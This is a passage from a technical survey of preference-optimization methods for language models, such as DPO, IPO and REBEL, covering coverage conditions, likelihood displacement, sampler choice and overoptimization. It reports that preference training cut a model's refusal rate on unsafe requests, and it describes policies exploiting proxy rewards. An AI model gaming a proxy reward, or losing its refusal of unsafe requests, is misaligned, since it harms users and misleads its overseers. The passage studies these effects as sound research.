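Squared loss did better when the model generated new responses throughout training. With four responses per prompt, it reached 77.9 percent at 8B, close to logistic loss at 78.6. At 70B, squared loss still trailed logistic loss, 78.5 percent to 85.7, and several of its runs crashed partway through.

The quality of the reward model mattered far more than the choice of loss. In another test, Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the preference dataset and used it in place of the judge while the policy generated new responses. Policies trained with either loss then won 57.3 percent of comparisons at 8B and about 53 percent at 70B, a drop of 21 to 33 points. As the table shows, DPO did much better by learning directly from that dataset's labels.

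This seems to conflict with the results of Fisch and colleagues, whose policies benefited from a reward model trained on the same labels that DPO used. The results probably differ because their policies trained only on stored responses, which were similar to those the reward model was trained on. A policy that trains on its own responses can shift toward ones that the reward model overrates.

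## When zero loss identifies the tilted policy

If a method cancels the normalizer or uses its correct value, the tilted policy has zero loss on any dataset. But a developer who has trained a policy to low loss needs to know whether it is the tilted policy. That depends on which responses the data contain and which of them appear together.

### Support conditions

The support of a distribution is the set of responses it gives nonzero probability. The IPO uniqueness theorem of Azar and colleagues requires μ and π_ref to have the same support, and it considers only policies with that support. Richemond and colleagues also require μ and π_ref to have the same support for DRO's policy and V to be unique.

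IPO's proof works with logits. Start at the minimum and change the logit of each response y by d(y). The loss then rises by

Σ_{y,y′} μ(y) μ(y′) · (d(y) − d(y′))²

This sum is zero only if every response in the support of μ has the same d. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the policy, so no other policy reaches the minimum. A response outside the support of μ appears in no term of the sum, so its logit can take any value without changing the sum.

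Azar and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions, a uniform reference policy, and data containing only y₁ and y₂, in equal numbers. If y₁ always beats y₂, as in the earlier two-response case, then at β = 1 a policy minimizes the loss whenever y₁ is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as y₂. The policies (0.622, 0.378, 0) and (0.062, 0.038, 0.9) both meet this condition.

A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, so every response is in the support of π_ref. Unlimited samples from π_ref would therefore meet the condition in both theorems. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens violate it even with unlimited data. Any real language-model dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so it is far from the limit the theorems describe.

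### Data on A and B only

Suppose the data for the three-response example contain only A and B. At β = 1, the pairwise loss is zero when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1, which means

π(A)/π(B) = (0.5/0.3) · e = 4.53

The tilted policy, (0.433, 0.096, 0.471), satisfies this equation, but so do (0.819, 0.181, 0), which never answers C, and (0.082, 0.018, 0.9), which answers C 90% of the time. These two policies also fit the data perfectly, but their penalized rewards J are 0.506 and 0.727, compared with 0.9 for the untrained reference policy and 1.143 for the tilted policy.

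Learning V does not remove this freedom. DRO's loss is zero on A and B under the tilted policy with V = 1.143, under the second policy with V = 0.506, and under the third with V = 2.809. The argument that V must equal β log Z(x) relied on the probabilities of all the responses summing to one. Here the sum includes only A and B, whose total probability can be anything up to one, and V changes with that total.

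An exact normalizer would determine more of the policy. With V held at 1.143, zero loss requires π(A) = 0.433 and π(B) = 0.096 separately, which leaves 0.471 for C. If C stood for many unseen responses, their probabilities would still have to sum to 0.471, and only the split among them would be undetermined. The correct Z(x) includes the reward of every response, so it carries information about responses missing from the regression data. QRPO's closed form has this advantage over subtraction, as does A*-PO's estimate if it uses enough samples. The advantage is small for long responses, because the few in the data may have almost none of the total probability.

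### Which pairs connect

Pairwise losses also require the dataset's comparisons to connect all the responses to a prompt, either directly or through other responses. Each compared pair fixes the difference between two log-ratios, and adding these differences along a chain of comparisons gives the difference between any two responses in it. For example, comparing A with B and B with C is enough to determine A against C. If the comparisons connect every response, they determine all the differences, and the policy is unique.

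If the points fall into separate groups, the loss does not determine how probability is divided between the groups. With four responses and only the pairs A–B and C–D, a policy could put 99 percent of its probability on A and B, or on C and D, and have the same loss. This could happen if a dataset included both human-written and model-written answers but never compared one kind with the other. The same problem affects methods that center rewards within groups. If a method samples two groups of eight responses to one prompt and centers each group's rewards on that group's mean, the loss does not determine how probability is divided between them unless they share a response.

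IPO's loss stays above zero because its labels conflict, but the same condition makes its minimum unique. DPO requires a stronger condition, because its loss has a finite minimum only if the responses can't be divided into two sets where one set won every comparison with the other.

Even when a chain of comparisons connects two responses, the estimated difference between them can be imprecise. If each comparison has an independent error, the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances along the chain. Most preference datasets also have just one pair per prompt, which connects two responses and leaves all the others unconnected.

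### Falling probabilities of preferred responses

In practice, training on pairs of responses often makes both less likely. Pal and colleagues were among several groups to report this for DPO in 2024. They focused on pairs that differ by only a few edits. Their method, Smaug, adds a term to the loss that keeps the preferred response's log-probability high, as Hu and colleagues describe.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement, which it defines as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as training lowers the loss. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

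To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on a single prompt that asked for agreement or disagreement with a statement, with one-token responses. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability under DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Fall in preferred token | Opposing tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none listed |
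| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved mostly to other spellings of the preferred token, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, much of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO, so squared loss does not prevent the effect.

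Their explanation starts with how a model computes its logits. The network turns the prompt into a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding along the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

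A one-dimensional case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the only coordinate measures how affirmative a token is, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2, and the starting probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. With β = 0.25, the IPO loss is zero when the log-odds of No against Never have risen by 2. If only the hidden embedding can change, it has to move 2 units in the affirmative direction to reach zero loss, and the probabilities become 0.864 for Yes, 0.135 for No and 0.001 for Never. Starting from the same probabilities, a model with a separate logit for each token would reach zero loss at 0.041 for Yes, 0.951 for No and 0.008 for Never.

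For longer responses, Razin and colleagues sum the hidden embeddings along each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They call the result the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity), and it is higher when the model represents the two responses more similarly. Its derivation assumes that hidden embeddings can be trained freely, which they cannot, but in real datasets the score did identify the training pairs that contributed most to displacement.

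The effect can undo safety training. Preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on those in SORRY-Bench from 74.4 percent to 33.4 percent. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term to raise the probability of preferred responses.

A falling probability can be correct. The tilted policy itself lowers the probabilities of both A and B, although A beats B, because C is better than both. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, argue that such a fall is desirable when the dataset contains only mediocre responses and the model can infer from them that an unseen one is better. A misranked pair can also be correct, for the reason given in the discussion of IPO's fixed margin. At β = 2, the tilted policy makes C only 0.66 times as likely as A, although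 C has the higher reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, nevertheless treat such pairs as a breakdown of DPO's link to penalized reward.

### How training chooses among zero-loss policies

The loss is the same for every policy with π(A)/π(B) = 4.53, so which one training reaches may depend on the starting point, the way the network generalizes, and any extra terms in the loss.

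With a separate logit for each response, gradient descent on the A–B pair raises A's logit by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. This is the smallest change in the logits that fits the pair. In a model where responses share features, fitting the pair can also change C's logit. Suppose a single trainable weight multiplies a feature that is 1 for A and 0 for B. Fitting the pair sets the weight to 1, and the change in C's logit depends entirely on the value of C's feature.

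The last two columns of the table give the penalized reward if C is good, with a reward of 2 as before, and if it is bad, with a reward of −2. The data are the same in both cases because they never include C. Every policy except the reference has zero loss:

| How the policy arises | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | J if r(C) = 2 | J if r(C) = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
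| Separate logits | 0.683 | 0.151 | 0.166 | 0.936 | 0.273 |
| Shared feature, 2 for C | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 | 1.143 | −0.741 |
| Shared feature, −2 for C | 0.806 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.587 | 0.522 |
| Extra term for recorded responses | 0.819 | 0.181 | 0 | 0.506 | 0.506 |

Training on A and B recovers the tilted policy exactly when the feature matches the reward, including the probability of a response that wasn't in the training data, but a wrong feature can make the result worse than no training. Pretrained networks presumably have many features that track quality, which would explain why these methods work at all on such sparse data. In the No-and-Never experiments, the features push probabilities in the wrong direction.

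The last row comes from adding a small term that rewards high probability for the recorded responses, as Smaug and similar methods do for preferred ones. Among the zero-loss policies, this term favors the one that gives C zero probability. This protects against bad unseen responses but also rules out good ones.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) treats such terms as restrictions on the set of allowed policies. It treats early stopping the same way, since a short run of gradient descent can't move the weights far from where they began. Most published runs are short, so the policy they select probably depends heavily on the starting model.

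### REBEL's regret bound

Real training never reaches zero loss, so a useful guarantee has to say what a small loss implies. Gao and colleagues compare REBEL with any chosen policy π_c. After T rounds, at least one of the round policies has an average reward that falls short of π_c's by at most

2A · √(ln|Y| / T) + √(10 · C · ε)

The first part is the cost of moving in limited steps, and the second is the cost of imperfect regression. The symbols are:

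- **T** is the number of rounds, and |Y| is the number of possible responses.
- **A** is the largest size of the fitted advantage, meaning how far a response's fitted reward lies from the current policy's average.
- **ε** is the average squared error of each round's regression, measured on new pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs.
- **C** is the concentrability coefficient, the largest value of π_c(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses. It is infinite if π_c ever produces a response that μ never does.

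If A = 1 and there are 10^500 possible responses, bringing the first part down to 0.1 would take about 460,000 rounds. This assumes that training starts from a uniform distribution over all strings. The proof uses the KL divergence from the starting policy to π_c, which is at most ln|Y| under a uniform start. With a KL of 30, similar to the values in REBEL's summarization experiments, it would take 12,000 rounds, still far more than anyone runs. This part of the bound explains the direction of progress but is of little use for planning a training run.

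The second part is more informative. In the example with μ = π_ref, the coefficient is 2.36 if π_c is the tilted policy, because the probability of C rises from 0.2 to 0.471, and 5 if π_c always answers C. With ε = 0.001, the second part is 0.15 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. On a problem that the reference policy solves 1 percent of the time, a policy that keeps only the correct answers has a coefficient of 100, so the regression error has to be 100 times smaller than with perfect coverage. Gao and colleagues note that ε is typically inversely proportional to the number of pairs when the policy is log-linear and the reward is linear in the same features. Under those conditions, a coefficient 100 times larger requires 100 times as much data.

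The coefficient appears because training measures error under μ, while the guarantee concerns rewards under π_c. A response that π_c produces 100 times as often as μ can contribute 100 times as much error under π_c as under μ. The proof also requires the fit to be accurate on responses from the current policy, π_t, because π_c's advantage is measured relative to them, so REBEL draws one response of each pair from π_t. If both came from another source, the bound would need a second coefficient for how well that source covers π_t.

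REBEL's chat experiments departed from this scheme by pairing the best of five responses with the worst. Gao and colleagues argue that the best-of-five distribution covers better comparison policies and that the worst-of-five distribution still covers π_t. The second claim holds only formally, since at the 90th percentile of quality the worst-of-five density is 2,000 times lower than that of π_t. Together the two distributions do cover π_t well, because the average of their densities is never below 5/16 of π_t's. A proof would still have to account for the dependence between the best and worst responses in a group.

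The coverage requirement is stricter when preferences are cyclic. An equilibrium policy has to do well against every opponent, so in the version of the theorem for these games, μ must cover all policies instead of one.

### Offline and online coverage

Song and colleagues compare the coverage requirements of offline methods such as DPO and IPO with those of online RLHF. Both start from the same fixed comparisons, but in online RLHF the policy also generates new responses for a reward model to score.

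With μ = π_ref, their global coverage condition requires π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π and every response. A policy could put all its probability on any one response, so π_ref must give each response a probability of at least 1/C. In the example, C = 5. With 10^500 possible responses, at least one has a probability of 10^(−500) or less, so C must be at least 10^500.

The local condition requires the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. A finite bound always exists, but it can be large. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly e^10, or 22,000, to 0.1.

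Song and colleagues prove that offline methods need the global condition to guarantee reaching the optimum, while the local one is enough for online RLHF. Earlier counterexamples to DPO relied on unanimous preferences or arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Their counterexample holds with bounded rewards and without such errors.

In the example, suppose a reward model trained only on A and B scores both correctly but has no data on C. If it gives C a score of 0, online training gives C a probability of 0.108. For that probability to reach 0.9, the score would have to be 4.3. The KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates, so C can become common only if the reward model overrates it. IPO's loss on A and B, by contrast, is the same whether C's probability is 0 or 0.9. If the reference policy gave C zero probability, a policy that gave it 0.9 would have an infinite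 KL divergence from the reference and still fit the data perfectly.

Online training still needs good data. It constrains C's probability, which was otherwise unconstrained, but that probability is only as accurate as the reward model's guess about C, which depends on how well the model generalizes. REBEL and GVPO benefit similarly when they sample from the current policy, because a policy that drifted toward C would soon generate C, and the loss would then include C's reward.

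Song and colleagues also propose a compromise, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization). It keeps DPO's loss on the stored comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own new responses, which need no labels. In the example, the zero-loss policy closest to the reference in this KL is (0.643, 0.142, 0.215). Its penalized reward is 1.002 if C is good and 0.142 if C is bad, both slightly better than no training. On TL;DR summarization, HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL than DPO. It also beat DPO on general chat benchmarks.

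### Weaker conditions for offline training

The global condition doesn't account for how a network generalizes to unseen responses. Agarwal and colleagues replace it with a condition on a candidate policy's error, defined as the difference between its log-probabilities and those of the ideal policy, minus the average of that difference over the data. The average squared error under the ideal policy must be at most C times the average squared error under the data. For log-linear policies, the data need to cover the directions in which features vary, but not every response.

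When the shared feature is 2 for C, data with equal numbers of A and B responses and no C responses give a coefficient of 4.8, whereas the density ratio would be infinite. Agarwal and colleagues then bound the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the trained one. The bound grows with this coefficient and with the square root of the excess loss, and it is smaller for losses with more curvature, such as squared loss.

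Their main theorem makes a strong assumption for IPO, that one policy fits the average label of every pair exactly. With squared loss, this means that preference probabilities are linear in reward differences. Bradley–Terry probabilities generally are not, which is why IPO's average targets for A, B and C were inconsistent. An extension of the theorem allows approximate fits.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study the centered squared loss that GVPO uses, with several stored responses per prompt. They first find that, without importance weights for whole responses, the tilted policy is a stationary point of an off-policy update only if the baseline equals β log Z(x) at that policy. GVPO's group average meets this requirement, but the mean reward in Kimi's shortcut does not.

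For n prompts, they prove that the trained policy's penalized reward falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(H + B) · √((1 + C) · log(|Π|/ζ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − ζ. H is the response length and also bounds the total reward, B bounds β times the log-ratio, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, one of which must be the tilted policy. C measures coverage by the χ² divergence, which depends on the average of the density ratio instead of its maximum.

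This C must hold for every policy in Π. The shortfall of the trained policy π̂, β · KL(π̂‖π*), is an average over π̂'s own responses. Because we don't know before training which policy in Π will be π̂, the data must cover the responses of all of them.

Cao and colleagues then weaken the requirement by lowering the baseline slightly. Like a V that is too low in DRO, this pushes the policy toward the recorded responses, which is equivalent to adding a term for their log-probability. They interpret the push as pessimism, because the policy behaves as if unseen responses had the worst rewards consistent with the data. If the shift shrinks as 1/√n, the bound on how far the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy depends only on how well the data cover that one comparison policy.

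In the example, a vanishing shift selects (0.819, 0.181, 0), the last row of the earlier table. Its penalized reward of 0.506 is the highest that any policy restricted to A and B can achieve, so the guarantee holds exactly. When C is good, however, this reward is well below the untrained model's 0.9. The data do not cover the reference policy, so the theorem does not guarantee matching that policy's reward. The proof also requires the policy class to contain the normalized geometric mixtures of any two of its policies, which is hard to verify for a neural network.

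The remaining option is to collect the missing comparisons. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, do this for a version of IPO with two kinds of labels, one marking the better response and the other marking the more costly response, for example the more harmful one. Their method, PD-IPO, maximizes the win rate while limiting how often people judge the policy's response to be the costlier one. It first trains a policy on the quality labels alone, then uses that policy in a squared loss that trades quality against cost, without training a separate reward or cost model.

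The offline version still depends on coverage. The online version, O-PD-IPO, gathers new comparisons in every round and adds an exploration bonus, and its guarantee contains no coverage coefficient. The authors believe these are the first such results for the constrained problem. However, the online policy must generate informative responses and people must label them, so the difficulty shifts from the quality of an existing dataset to the number of new comparisons needed.

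## How the choice of pairs changes an imperfect fit

Even if the data include every response and connect every pair, training leads to the tilted policy only if the network can represent that policy. If no policy in the model class matches all the targets at once, some errors will remain. The sampling distribution μ determines where they remain, because pairs that appear more often have more weight in the average loss.

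### A policy with one trainable weight

Take three responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ with rewards 0, 1 and 1, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The only available policies are

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(θ · φ(y))

where φ is 0, 1 and 2 for the three responses and θ is the only trainable weight. The tilted policy makes y₂ and y₃ equally likely and y₁ less likely, which no value of θ can do. The loss on each pair is smallest at a different θ:

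- For y₁ and y₂, the loss is (θ − 1)², so the best value is 1.
- For y₂ and y₃, the loss is θ², so the best value is 0.
- For y₁ and y₃, the loss is (2θ − 1)², so the best value is 0.5.

If the three pairs are equally common, the average loss is smallest at θ = 0.5. The table gives the resulting policies and their penalized rewards J:

| | θ | π(y₁) | π(y₂) | π(y₃) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
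| Only y₁–y₂ pairs | 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| Only y₂–y₃ pairs (same as no training) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| All pairs equally | 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.735 |
| Highest J in this family | 0.429 | 0.204 | 0.314 | 0.482 | 0.737 |
| Tilted policy (unattainable) | – | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.763 |

Training only on y₁–y₂ pairs fits them perfectly but makes the policy worse than no training. Including all three kinds of pairs doesn't prevent this. If 98 percent of pairs are y₁–y₂ and the other two kinds make up 1 percent each, θ is still 0.971.

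When both responses are independent draws from μ, the solution is θ = Cov_μ(φ, r)/Var_μ(φ), the slope of an ordinary regression of reward on φ. In general, training projects π* onto the set of available policies, which means it finds the policy π closest to π* as measured by Var_μ(log(π/π*)). Changing μ changes this measure of distance, so it can change which policy is closest.

Other weights have the same effect. Zhang shows that dividing each response's squared error by its length changes an imperfect solution but not an exact one. If their squared errors are equal, a 100-token response then counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token one.

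### The factor π/μ

The policy with the highest J is also the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), because J falls short of its maximum by β times that divergence. In the example, it has θ = 0.429, while least squares with uniform sampling gives 0.5. The gradients show where the difference comes from. Write e(y) = β log(π(y)/π*(y)) for the error on one response. The gradient of −J is

E_{y∼μ}[ (π(y)/μ(y)) · e(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

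and the regression gradient with the exact normalizer is, up to a constant, the same average without the factor π/μ. That factor is 1 for every response if the current policy generated the data, so the two gradients then agree. In the example, θ = 0.429 is the value at which least squares on the policy's own responses gives back the same policy. Starting from uniform samples, we can solve the regression, draw new responses from the result and solve again, with the reference policy unchanged. The successive values of θ are 0.5, 0.417, 0.431 and 0.428. Fresh samples can therefore improve the fit of a limited network even when the old data covered every response.

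The two gradients differ more as the policy moves away from the sampler. If the policy makes each token of a 500-token response 1 percent more likely than the sampler did, π/μ is 1.01^500, or about 145. Maximizing J would weight that response 145 times as heavily as the regression does. Compared with maximizing J, the regression therefore underweights errors in responses that the policy now favors and overweights errors in responses it has almost stopped producing. The difference in weighting matters only to the extent that the network can't fit every response.

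IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG, which share an equilibrium, differ in the same way. Calandriello and colleagues show that both gradients average the same quantity, but Nash-MD-PG averages it over responses from the current policy and IPO-MD over responses from the mixture.

Asynchronous training can produce conflicting targets that even a model with unlimited capacity could not fit. In Zhang's method, the checkpoint that generated a response also serves as its reference policy, so data from different checkpoints have different tilted policies. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 1 and β = 1. An old checkpoint produced them equally often, and a newer one produced the better response e times as often as the other. The target log-odds of the better response are 1 for the old data and 2 for the new. With equal numbers of independent pairs from each checkpoint, the fitted log-odds are 1.44, closer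 to the old target because more of the old checkpoint's pairs contain both responses.

### Weights and opponents in IPO

In REBEL, μ affects only the weights, because the difference in reward between two responses does not depend on how often either appears. In IPO, μ also affects each response's win rate, which is measured against responses drawn from μ. Changing μ therefore changes IPO's result even if the network can fit the win rates exactly.

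Suppose again that A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If 80 percent of the samples are C and the rest are split evenly, IPO's exact solution at β = 0.1 is (0.207, 0.024, 0.769). If 80 percent are B instead, it is (0.316, 0.020, 0.664). A and C both usually beat B, so the gap between their win rates is smaller when most opponents are B (0.166) than when most are C (0.223).

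The opponents and the weights have to match because of how least squares fits pairwise targets. Suppose each pair has a target t(y, y′) that changes sign when the responses swap places, and we want one score per response whose differences fit these targets. If both responses are drawn independently from μ, the best score for y is the average of t(y, y′) over opponents from μ. Averaged over many labels, IPO's target for a pair is (p − ½)/β, so the best score is the win rate against μ minus one half, divided by β. A method that estimates win rates separately, as SPPO does, could use different distributions for the opponents and the weights, but IPO's labeled pairs determine both.

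*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, by Chen and colleagues, shows that for some preferences with a consistent ranking, some choice of μ can put the best response in any position except last. This can't happen under strong transitivity, which requires that people prefer the first of three ranked responses to the third at least as clearly as they prefer the first to the second or the second to the third. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property.

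Even then, μ affects how concentrated the policy becomes. Chen and colleagues prove that when a few good responses compete and a long tail loses to all of them, sampling better responses more often widens the gaps among the top responses. It can also narrow a gap, as in the example, where moving the samples from B to C reduces the gap between A and B from 0.223 to 0.166.

### Mixed sources and selected pairs

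The proof by Azar and colleagues that binary labels can replace win rates requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same distribution. If every pair instead contains one human-written answer and one model-written answer, with no overlap between the two sets, IPO scores each human answer by its wins against the model's answers, and each model answer by its wins against the human ones. Two human answers might win 99 and 97 percent of their comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, people would prefer the first to the second 75 percent of the time, but IPO separates their log-ratios by only 0.02/β. If the two sets overlap, a shared response's score is a weighted combination of its results against both sets of opponents, which generally isn't a win rate against any single distribution.

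Selecting the best and worst of N samples breaks the assumption in another way. Suppose a reward model with continuous scores selects and labels the pairs, so the best response always wins. With N = 2, there is no selection and the theorem holds. The fitted log-ratio rises linearly with a response's quantile, by 1/β from the worst response to the best. With N = 3, the exact solution rises by only 0.72/β, and it is four times as steep at the median as at either end. The difference between the 75th percentile and the best response falls from 0.25/β to 0.12/β.

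As N grows, the solution approaches a step function, with one log-ratio for the top half of responses and another, 1/(2β) lower, for the bottom half. Selection therefore trains the policy to avoid bad responses but provides little information about which good responses are best.

Selection also affects methods that center a group of rewards. Zhang's formula for the intercept, the mean reward plus β · KL(μ‖π), assumes unfiltered samples. If developers drop responses based on their outcomes, the group mean estimates a different quantity.

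### Designing the sampler

In REBEL, the choice of pairs changes only the weights of an imperfect fit. Gao and colleagues cite coverage and a larger reward gap as reasons for pairing the best of N samples with the worst.

When log-ratios are linear in the score and the noise is the same for every response, a pair with a larger score gap gives more information about the slope. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared gap is 2 for two random responses and about 6.2 for the best and worst of five. The best and worst therefore give about three times as much information about the slope as a random pair. They provide 77 percent of the information in all five responses, and gradients are needed for only those two.

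The same choice can worsen the fit when the linear model is wrong, because extreme pairs provide little information about the responses in between. In the one-parameter example, selecting from a large sample leaves only pairs that contain y₁. If y₂ and y₃ are equally likely to be paired with it, θ becomes 0.6. Unselected pairs give 0.5, which is closer to the best value of 0.429. Gao and colleagues report that a larger gap helped in practice, but their published experiment with selected pairs also changed the batch size, base model and reward model, so it does not isolate the effect of selection.

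Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) study which pairs make DPO converge fastest in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, so every sampler with full coverage leads to the same policy and only the speed differs. With uniform sampling, the largest error in any reward difference is at most 0.588^T after T steps. Two mixed samplers lower this bound to 0.5^(2^T − 1) and 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling, and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the two mixed samplers.

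Uniform sampling is slower because of the logistic curve. The DPO gradient for a pair is roughly its error multiplied by σ′, the slope of the curve at that pair's reward difference. The slope is 1/4 for equal rewards and much smaller for very unequal ones, so unequal pairs learn slowly. The mixed samplers choose pairs in proportion to

1/σ′(r(y) − r(y′)) = 2 + exp(r(y) − r(y′)) + exp(r(y′) − r(y))

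The constant 2 corresponds to uniform pairs. The exponentials correspond to pairs with one response drawn in proportion to exp(r) and the other in proportion to exp(−r). The faster sampler requires the true rewards, while the other sampler estimates them as β times the current log-ratios.

This advantage does not carry over to REBEL or IPO, because the mixed samplers make logistic loss behave more like squared loss, which REBEL and IPO already use. Squared loss has the same curvature for every pair, so in this idealized setting one gradient step of the right size on uniform pairs gives the exact answer. Shi and colleagues interpret pairs of best-of-K and worst-of-K responses as an approximation to the exponential part of their sampler, but that reason for choosing extreme pairs applies only to logistic loss.

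They also prove that the current policy π's shortfall in J is at most its average error in reward differences over pairs with one response from π* and the other from π. Their practical sampler therefore stays near π and draws some pairs directly from it. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2), which exaggerates π's changes from π_ref, and the other comes from one proportional to π^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2), which partly reverses them.

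The table gives win rates over the reference model on test prompts after three rounds of DPO:

| Source of pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the current policy's responses. The mixed sampler beats the next best method by 2.0 points on Safe-RLHF and by 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where its results varied by 1.7 points between runs. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, which is suitable for testing the theory but is a weaker measure of quality as people would judge it.

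### Repeated rounds of IPO

When the trained policy generates the next round's data, μ changes with it. Chen and colleagues model this with two settings, λ and α. A fraction λ of the samples comes from the current policy π_t and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy for the round is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with π_t. Each round solves IPO exactly.

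Consider a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with probability ½ + a. With a uniform starting reference and fixed source, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. Chen and colleagues prove that nearby policies keep oscillating instead of settling there if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

With 60 percent preferences and λ = 1, this happens when β is below 0.058 for α = 0 and below 0.13 for α = 0.9. For α = 1, it happens at every β, as when SPPO's exact rounds cycle. It happens partly because each round is solved completely. For α below 1, sufficiently small steps toward each round's solution would make policies near the equilibrium converge to it at any β.

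When preferences are strictly ranked, the policy risks collapsing onto one response. If the policy converges, its log-ratio to the original reference equals the win rate divided by β(1 − α), plus a constant, so at α = 0.95 the effective temperature is a twentieth of the chosen β. Chen and colleagues prove that at α = 1, under strong transitivity, all the probability eventually moves to the top response.

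They simulated these rounds on preferences built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rate responses on several attributes. They kept 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with strongly transitive ones. Raising α or λ/β produced stronger oscillations on average in the cyclic sets and nearly deterministic policies in the strongly transitive ones. They chose a random attribute for each comparison, which can itself create cycles, and did not train a language model. The simulation therefore supports the equations but is weaker evidence of how often real training will oscillate.

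### Logistic loss without Bradley–Terry

DPO's exact solution does not depend on μ if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry and the data cover every response. IPO's solution can depend on μ even under these conditions, because its average targets for different pairs are inconsistent with one another.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the corresponding inconsistency for DPO. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that people prefer y to y′. If each response had a reward, these log-odds would be reward differences, and their sum around any three responses would be zero:

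f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0

The left side is the curl of the triangle. The triangle-curl, I, is the average squared curl of a triangle formed by three independent draws from the sampling distribution. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

Wills and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough network, DPO's loss can come within I/24 of the lowest loss any predictor of the comparisons could reach. If all true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is at least δ²I/6. A larger network can't remove this gap, because it comes from giving each response a single score.

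For a 60 percent cycle with three equally common responses, I is 0.329. The gap is 0.0134, which lies between the bounds of 0.0088 and 0.0137. DPO's best policy here is the reference policy, since no response should get a higher score than the others.

Preferences can also have curl without a cycle. Suppose people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each 60 percent of the time. Given the first two preferences, Bradley–Terry would require people to prefer X to Z 69 percent of the time. DPO's fitted reward gap between X and Z then depends on how often each pair is sampled. The gap is 0.54 if all three pairs are equally common, close to 0.41 if almost every pair is X–Z, and close to 0.81 if X–Z pairs are rare and the other two are equally common.

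## Overoptimization under squared and logistic losses

All of these methods train on a substitute for quality, such as a reward model's scores, a judge's preferences or a limited set of human labels. Training can keep improving performance on the substitute after the responses have stopped getting better, and can then make them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained a proxy reward model on its labels and tracked the gold score while optimizing against the proxy. The gold score followed a different curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N sampling, and the coefficients of both curves changed smoothly with the proxy's size.

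Policies trained with DPO or IPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but their true quality can still fall while the training loss improves. The argument for IPO in bandit problems was that its finite target keeps log-probability ratios from growing without bound when every label agrees. If the same holds for language models, squared loss should lead to less overoptimization than logistic loss.

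### What each loss does to a wide gap

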